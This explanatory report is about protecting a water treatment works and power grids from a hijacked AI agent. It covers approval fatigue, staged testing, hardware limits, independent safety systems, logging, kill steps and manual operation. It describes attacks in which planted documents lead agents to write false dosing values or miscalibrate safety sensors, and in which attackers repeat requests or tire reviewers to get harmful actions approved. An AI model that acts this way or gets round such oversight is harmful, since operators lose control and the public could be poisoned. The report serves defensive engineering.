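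The works' risk calculation assumed that a person's approval reduces the risk by a factor of 10, so the approver would have to stop 90% of harmful changes. If approvers let 40% through, the factor is 2.5. Together with the control-system limits and the safety function, approval would then reduce the risk by a factor of 2,500, slightly more than the 2,000 the works needs. Yan's participants weren't engineers and the agent wasn't under attack, so 2.5 is only an illustration. For a silent defect, the factor could be close to 1.

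Frequent requests for approval make it less useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working, so developers shouldn't read it as growing trust.

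An attacker can get a harmful request approved by repeating it or by tiring the reviewer. Simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests when fresh. If the attacker can keep asking, the chance that at least one of ten requests gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. In simulations without a policy gate, a fully compromised model got a severe action approved in 93% of cases when the reviewer never tired, and in every case when the reviewer did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

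Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent's logs are usually too long and complex for a person to inspect, so reading them in full is not a realistic remedy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening without relying on the agent.

Automation can also erode the skill needed to judge its work. Dissanayake and colleagues cite older research which found that people who only supervise a task lose practice at doing it. An engineer who no longer writes dosing logic may be slower to spot a missing cap. None of these studies observed control-room staff, who know their plant and are responsible for its water. They may do better than the participants, but a tired operator on a night shift could do worse.

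### Approvals that give the reviewer something to check

The works could replace the "approve" button with a form like this one:

```
CHANGE     stored tank strength        125 → 25 g/l
EFFECT     pump rate at normal flow    4 → 20 l/h

(16 after correction)
SOURCE     contractor's service report, unconfirmed
MEASURED   tank sample, today          ______ g/l
```

Ordinary software fills in the first three lines from the program comparison, the simulation and the document records, and leaves out the agent's summary. The approver has to measure the tank and enter the result, and the software blocks the change if the number doesn't match. Even a tired engineer would notice the difference between 125 and 25. CISA similarly recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

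Sending reviewers fewer requests should help if they are the right ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled reviewer fatigue and found that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, because each request uses up attention. But Yan's results show that reducing the number of requests isn't enough. One group set rules in advance for actions such as spending and deleting. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. The group with rules had chosen "ask me" for most of them, so they still decided case by case, and they usually said yes.

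Sorting requests by consequence makes more sense. The works could review new labels for operator screens in one weekly batch, but consider every change to doses, caps or alarms separately. It could also limit how many requests an agent may make for one task. If the reviewer rejects 90% of an attacker's requests, as in the simulation, the attacker has a 19% chance of success with a limit of two requests, compared with 65% with a limit of ten.

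A second approver helps most when the two people check different things. If each independently missed 40% of harmful changes, 16% would get past both. Two colleagues who read the same summary are likely to make the same mistake, so one should compare the old and new programs while the other measures the tank. The works should always require both approvals for an irreversible change, such as new firmware.

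### From the test bench to live writes

An operations agent that acts on the plant needs gradual testing too. CISA advises operators to begin on equipment built for testing, continue with realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and move to production only after enough testing. For the works' setpoint agent, the stages might look like this, with invented limits:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What the works needs to see before the next stage |
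|---|---|---|
| Test bench | Read old data and write to a simulated PLC | Sensible suggestions, including with faulty sensors and planted documents |
| Spare PLC | Write to a real PLC that controls a simulated process | Safe doses through restarts and lost connections |
| Read-only | Read live data and record suggestions that nobody applies | Suggestions that agree with laboratory results over a full summer |
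| Narrow writes | Move the setpoint between 0.95 and 1.05 during staffed hours | Three months without an unexplained request |
| Wider writes | Move the setpoint between 0.8 and 1.2 | Continued review of the gate's records |

The read-only stage has to include a summer because the agent's main job is to compensate for chlorine loss on warm afternoons. A month of good suggestions in January would be little evidence of how the agent will perform in July. Good performance also doesn't prove that the agent can resist an attack, because an attacker may wait until the agent has write access. The works should therefore repeat the planted-document tests at every stage.

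Test results apply only to the agent as it was tested. In Tu and colleagues' tests, SemaPLC scored between 31 and 65 depending on the model it used. A new standing instruction could change how an agent handles a contractor's report, and a new tool gives a hijacked agent another action to misuse. Even when nothing changes, one good run is weak evidence. Yan had a language model classify ten ambiguous software tools ten times each by the actions they could perform, and the labels for five of the tools varied between runs.

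SemaPLC's rule for code also suits the agent, so any change to the model, prompt or tools should cancel the agent's earlier test results. Repeating the tests could be a nuisance with a cloud model that its supplier updates often. The works can reduce the burden by asking the supplier to keep a fixed version available and by automating the test-bench stage. It should also switch the agent to read-only as soon as anything changes, and restore write access only after the new version has passed the same tests.

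## Protection that holds when the agent is compromised

Suppose every software check at the example waterworks has failed, so only equipment that the PLC can't command still protects customers. An attacker has hijacked the coding agent, an engineer has loaded the agent's program, and the PLC now runs the dosing pump at its full 20 litres an hour. That adds 2,500 grams of chlorine to 500 cubic metres of water every hour, a dose of 5 milligrams per litre.

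### Limits built into the equipment

The simplest such protection is a smaller pump. With the setpoint at 1.2 milligrams per litre and the full 20% correction, the works needs about 5.8 litres of hypochlorite an hour. A pump that can deliver at most 6 litres an hour would hold the dose to 1.5 milligrams per litre, whatever program controls it. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* gives a similar example, in which the size of a pipe limits how fast lye can enter the water. A narrow pipe would suit this works less well, because most dosing pumps push out a fixed volume with each stroke and narrowing the pipe mainly raises the pressure.

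The small pump protects less well when the flow is low. If demand falls to 200 cubic metres an hour at night, pumping 6 litres an hour gives a concentration of 3.75 milligrams per litre. The danger is greatest when the water stops, because an hour of pumping into 10 cubic metres of still water would produce 75 milligrams per litre, and customers would receive that water once the flow resumed.

A hardwired trip, made of switches and relays with no software, can prevent a compromised agent from running a pump dry. Moving water pushes a paddle that holds a switch closed, and the pump draws its power through the switch. When the water stops, the paddle drops back and the pump loses power. An attacker would have to alter the equipment by hand, on site, to change this.

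A spring-loaded relief valve protects against excess pressure. If the attacker closes a valve in the dosing line while the pump runs, the pressure could burst a pipe and spray hypochlorite over anyone nearby. The relief valve opens first, at perhaps 7 bar, and returns the liquid to the tank. It does not prevent an overdose, which involves no unusual pressure.

Physical limits also restrict the operators. After heavy rain, dirty water may use up so much chlorine that the works has to add 2.5 milligrams per litre, or 10 litres of hypochlorite an hour. The small pump can't deliver that. The works could keep the old pump as a spare with its power switch padlocked off, so that someone has to walk over and unlock the switch to use the pump.

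### The safety instrumented system

The works' safety instrumented system has three parts of its own, and the PLC uses none of them:

1. **Sensor.** A second chlorine analyser measures the dosed water.
2. **Logic.** A separate safety controller compares the reading with 3 milligrams per litre.
3. **Switch.** Above that limit, the controller releases a relay in the pump's power supply, and the pump stops. It stays off until a person resets it at the panel.

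The relay needs a constant current to stay closed. A broken wire or a dead controller therefore also stops the pump.

The system can't react until the dosed water reaches the analyser. If that takes five minutes, about 42 cubic metres of water will already contain 5 milligrams per litre. Full mixing in a 3,000-cubic-metre storage tank would raise the average from 1.0 to only about 1.06 milligrams per litre. Without a tank, the first customers on the pipe would get the full dose.

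An attacker who knows the limit can also stay just below it. The table shows the worst overdose an attacker in full control of the PLC could cause.

| Protection | At 500 cubic metres an hour | At 200 cubic metres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 mg/l until the tank is empty | 12.5 mg/l until the tank is empty |
| Safety system | 5 mg/l for minutes, or almost 3 indefinitely | 12.5 mg/l for minutes, or almost 3 indefinitely |
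| 6-litre pump | 1.5 mg/l | 3.75 mg/l |
| Both | 1.5 mg/l | 3.75 mg/l for minutes, or almost 3 indefinitely |

The pump and the safety system each stop a dose that the other would allow. The pump prevents the daytime dose of 2.5 that the safety system would not stop, and the safety system cuts off the nighttime dose of 3.75 that the pump allows.

### How independence is lost

A safety system can protect a plant from a hijacked agent only if the safety system isn't compromised too. Plants often give up the safety system's independence for convenience.

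| What the two systems share | How one hijack defeats both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering workstation | The attacker loads altered logic into both controllers | A second workstation for safety logic only |
| Network | Anything that can reach the PLC can also reach the safety controller | No inbound connection; the safety controller reports its status through a wired contact |
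| Analyser | One false reading blinds both | A separate analyser for each |
| Maintenance agent | Its work orders disable or miscalibrate the safety analyser | A person writes work orders for safety equipment |
| Coding agent | The same false figure enters both programs | Engineers write the safety logic |

Many safety controllers have a physical key switch with "run" and "program" positions. In the run position, the controller does not accept new logic. Engineers may leave the switch in the program position after a change so they don't have to walk back to it for the next one, and then anyone who can reach the controller over the network can rewrite its logic. Staff at the plant that Triton attacked had left the switch in that position. Operators should keep the key in a locked cabinet and have an alarm sound whenever the switch is in the program position.

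The maintenance agent is a less obvious threat because it never touches the safety controller. To calibrate the safety analyser, a technician dips it in a test solution of known strength and adjusts the reading to match. Suppose the solution contains 2 milligrams per litre, but the hijacked agent's work order gives the strength as 1. If the technician follows the order, the analyser will then show half the true value. The pump will trip only at a true dose of 6 milligrams per litre, which even the 20-litre pump can't reach at the usual flow. The works therefore has no protection, even though the separate sensor, logic and switch all function.

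### The rule for agents and what it costs

The plant's operators can turn this into a rule for placing agents. For every unacceptable accident, at least one protection that is enough by itself must be beyond the reach of every agent. An agent's reach includes the files that engineers load for it and the work orders that technicians follow.

Under this rule, an agent that helps write the dosing program can't also write the safety program, set the trip value or schedule the safety analyser's calibration. Giving those jobs to a second copy of the agent doesn't help, since the same false document could deceive both.

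The works has only one safety function, so the rule might require a second workstation and a few days of an engineer's time each year. If a refinery had 500 safety functions and an agent could save two hours a year on the paperwork for each, the refinery would give up a saving of 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one engineer's working year. It could recover some of that time by letting an agent read exported test records and point out overdue tests, as long as the staff kept their own calendar.

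### Finding what must be physically impossible

No plant can put mechanical limits on everything, so it has to choose where to put them. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) to help make that choice. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the process and can afford the necessary equipment. A hijacked agent fits that assumption well because it starts with valid credentials and the plant's manuals.

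Unlike the layer calculation, CCE sets aside how likely an attack is and starts from the damage. It has four phases:

| Phase | What the team does | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence prioritization | Lists the worst events a digital attack could cause and scores them | An overdose and undisinfected water rank far above a wiped historian |
| System-of-systems analysis | Maps the systems involved and looks for "unverified trust" | The PLC uses a tank strength that came from a contractor's report |
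| Consequence-based targeting | Plans the attack and lists what the attacker would need | The pump's capacity, the trip value and a sample work order, all of which the maintenance agent can read |
| Mitigations and protections | Removes the physical effect or, failing that, makes the attack harder and recovery easier | A smaller pump and a flow switch |

Freeman and colleagues suggest scoring on criteria such as safety, cost, area affected and outage length, each rated 0, 1, 3 or 5. The works could give an overdose a 5 for safety and a wiped historian a 0.

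CCE distinguishes between protections, which make the event impossible by digital means, and mitigations, which only make it harder to cause or easier to survive. In the laboratory's example, a PLC controls the pump that fills a tank, and the protection is a separate float switch that cuts the pump's power when the level gets too high. By that standard, the policy gate, the approval form and the agent's training are mitigations. The safety instrumented system runs software, so it counts as a protection only if an attacker can't reach that software.

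*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that the laboratory began the work in 2016 with $300,000 and first tried it with the utility Florida Power and Light. It has since carried out more than 35 training and security engagements. In one, a natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline identified a handful of compressor stations and digital assets that needed better security. These are the laboratory's accounts of its own successes. They don't show how many attacks the method has prevented, but the case for using a float switch doesn't depend on that evidence.

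Adoption is still limited. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, found that 29% used CCE or a related method in their recovery planning. A full study takes a lot of work, but a small works could cover its dosing pump in an afternoon by asking what the pump could do at full speed, at every flow, if an attacker controlled the PLC.

### Noticing the hijack

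Physical limits reduce the damage a compromised agent can do, but operators need good records to detect that it is working for an attacker. CISA advises them to log an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine. The log lets an investigator list every change the agent has made since a suspicious document arrived. The inputs matter as much as the commands because they contain the attacker's planted text.

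When an engineer loads a program that the coding agent wrote, the PLC's log shows the engineer's name, so the works should also record which agent wrote the file. It should store all these records where no agent can edit them.

Alarms on unusual commands are useful only if false alarms are rare. If the setpoint agent sends ten commands a day and an alarm wrongly flags 1% of them, operators would see about 37 false alarms a year. At the rate used in the risk calculation, one hijack in 50 years, that is roughly 1,800 false alarms for each real hijack. An alarm on something the agent never has reason to do, such as sending new logic to the PLC, would almost never be false.

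The hypochlorite tank normally supplies 4.4 litres an hour, or 35 litres in an eight-hour shift, but at a dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre it supplies 80 litres a shift. An operator who reads the gauge on the side of the tank once a shift would catch this overdose, which the safety system does not respond to, without any AI, although some hours late.

Plants are generally slow to notice intrusions. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that respondents to the latest SANS survey detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Human operators noticed 20% of incidents. Seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools, sponsored the survey, but even detection within a day would be far too slow for an overdose.

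An attack can also look like equipment wearing out. Control Global's *Water utilities make water, not packets* describes a pump-station failure at the Clayton County Water Authority that led to low pressure and a precautionary boil-water notice. The authority later disclosed that it was investigating whether unauthorised activity, possibly involving PLCs, had caused or contributed to the failure. Restarting or replacing a controller straight away may erase the evidence, so staff should copy its program first if they can do so safely.

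### Stopping the agent and restoring the plant

Once the operators suspect a hijack, they should be able to stop the agent in a minute or two:

1. **Cut the network path.** A switch in the control room disconnects the agent's computer.
2. **Cancel its credentials.** Staff revoke every key the agent holds, then check that the old keys no longer work. Cline skipped that check and had deleted the wrong key.
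3. **Freeze its unfinished work.** This includes work orders, scheduled tasks and programs that nobody has loaded yet.
4. **Restore the default setpoint.** The PLC returns to 1.0 milligram per litre instead of keeping the agent's last value.

The first two steps are both needed because an existing connection may stay open after the key is revoked, and an attacker who has copied the key can still use it from another computer if only the connection is closed. Any operator on shift should be allowed to stop the agent. A needless stop does little harm here because the PLC can dose the water without the agent.

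The works then has to restore everything the agent may have changed. CISA advises operators to maintain a known good state that they can restore from a backup. For the works, that means keeping copies of the PLC program, the safety program and their settings on a disk that no agent can reach. If it keeps only 30 daily copies and a false tank strength goes unnoticed for 60 days, every copy will contain the false value. The works should therefore keep older copies too, and measure the tank's strength again before trusting any of them. It must also clear the agent's memory and find the planted document, or the restored agent may read the document again.

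In Christopher's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had backup or recovery procedures for OT, but only 33% tested recovery. Nearly a fifth of incidents took more than a month to fix. Hinton reports that in the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 46% among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and included control systems in their wider recovery planning. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and Hinton cites a finding by the data-protection company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

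### Running the plant by hand

At the example works, the first fallback is to run the PLC without the agent. If the attacker has altered the PLC program, the operators must dose by hand until they can restore it. They set the pump to 4.4 litres an hour, take a water sample every hour and adjust the pump whenever the flow changes. WaterWorld points out that manual operation is less efficient but gives the repair team time to work without putting the public at risk.

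Manual running also takes a lot of people. A job that the PLC normally does alone takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week to cover, or just over four people working five shifts each. If manual running creates six such jobs, the works needs about 25 trained people out of its 80 employees.

In the 2026 SANS survey, only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, a finding the OT Cyber Coalition used in its November report. Christopher (2026), in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, presented the results on 10 November. The survey asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely without central control for that long. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. The result therefore doesn't show that 85% of plants would fail.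 Many of the respondents who did not know had probably never tried.

Senior security managers were more confident. In a separate, smaller survey, all of them expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's office IT, though 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. They answered a different question, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But only 58% of their programmes required plant managers and frontline operators to attend incident drills, while 83% required office IT security staff to attend.

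Water utilities may be better prepared than most. According to a SANS Institute summary, 61% of water facilities had confirmed through testing that they could operate manually, although the summary doesn't mention a 48-hour threshold. Water treatment is slow enough for people to manage by hand, as long as enough of them know how to do it.

Agents could reduce that number by taking away practice. Suppose five operators share two dose adjustments a day, so each makes about 146 a year. If an agent takes over and is out of service for four days a year, each operator makes only one or two, and only when something has already gone wrong. New staff may never learn the job.

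Few employees may have the skill even now. Zorz reports that 68% of the practitioners said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. The works could switch its agent off for one day each week, which would give each operator about 21 adjustments a year and also test the stop switch. The works would lose a seventh of the agent's benefit, but that seems worthwhile for a fallback that works.

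### Where stopping is itself a harm

The safety system at the works stops the chlorine pump to prevent an overdose, but this can leave the water undisinfected. An attacker who can't overdose the water could switch off the chlorine instead, or trigger the safety system to do it. The works should therefore also stop the intake pumps when chlorine is too low, so that no untreated water enters the supply. A full 3,000-cubic-metre tank would then serve customers for six hours at the usual flow. If nobody has started manual dosing by then, operators must choose between sending out undisinfected water and letting the pressure fall, which can draw contamination into the pipes and leave firefighters without water.

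A power grid has no tank of stored supply to draw on, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Freeman and colleagues note that some automatic functions on the grid are too fast for people to perform manually. Tripping a turbine to protect it also removes its output from the grid. An attacker could exploit this by making protective equipment disconnect healthy lines, or by feeding operators false data so that they cut customers off.

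A power company therefore can't rely on stopping everything when an agent is hijacked. Each generator needs a local controller that the agent can't change, which keeps the generator running within fixed limits after the agent loses its connection. The company should also limit how much generation any one agent can affect. If a small grid keeps 100 megawatts in reserve, an agent that can trip 80 megawatts might cost the company money without causing an outage, while one that can trip 300 could leave 200 megawatts of demand without power. For a company with many small wind farms, that limit has to cover all the sites that use the same agent, because one planted document could cause the agent to stop them all at once.
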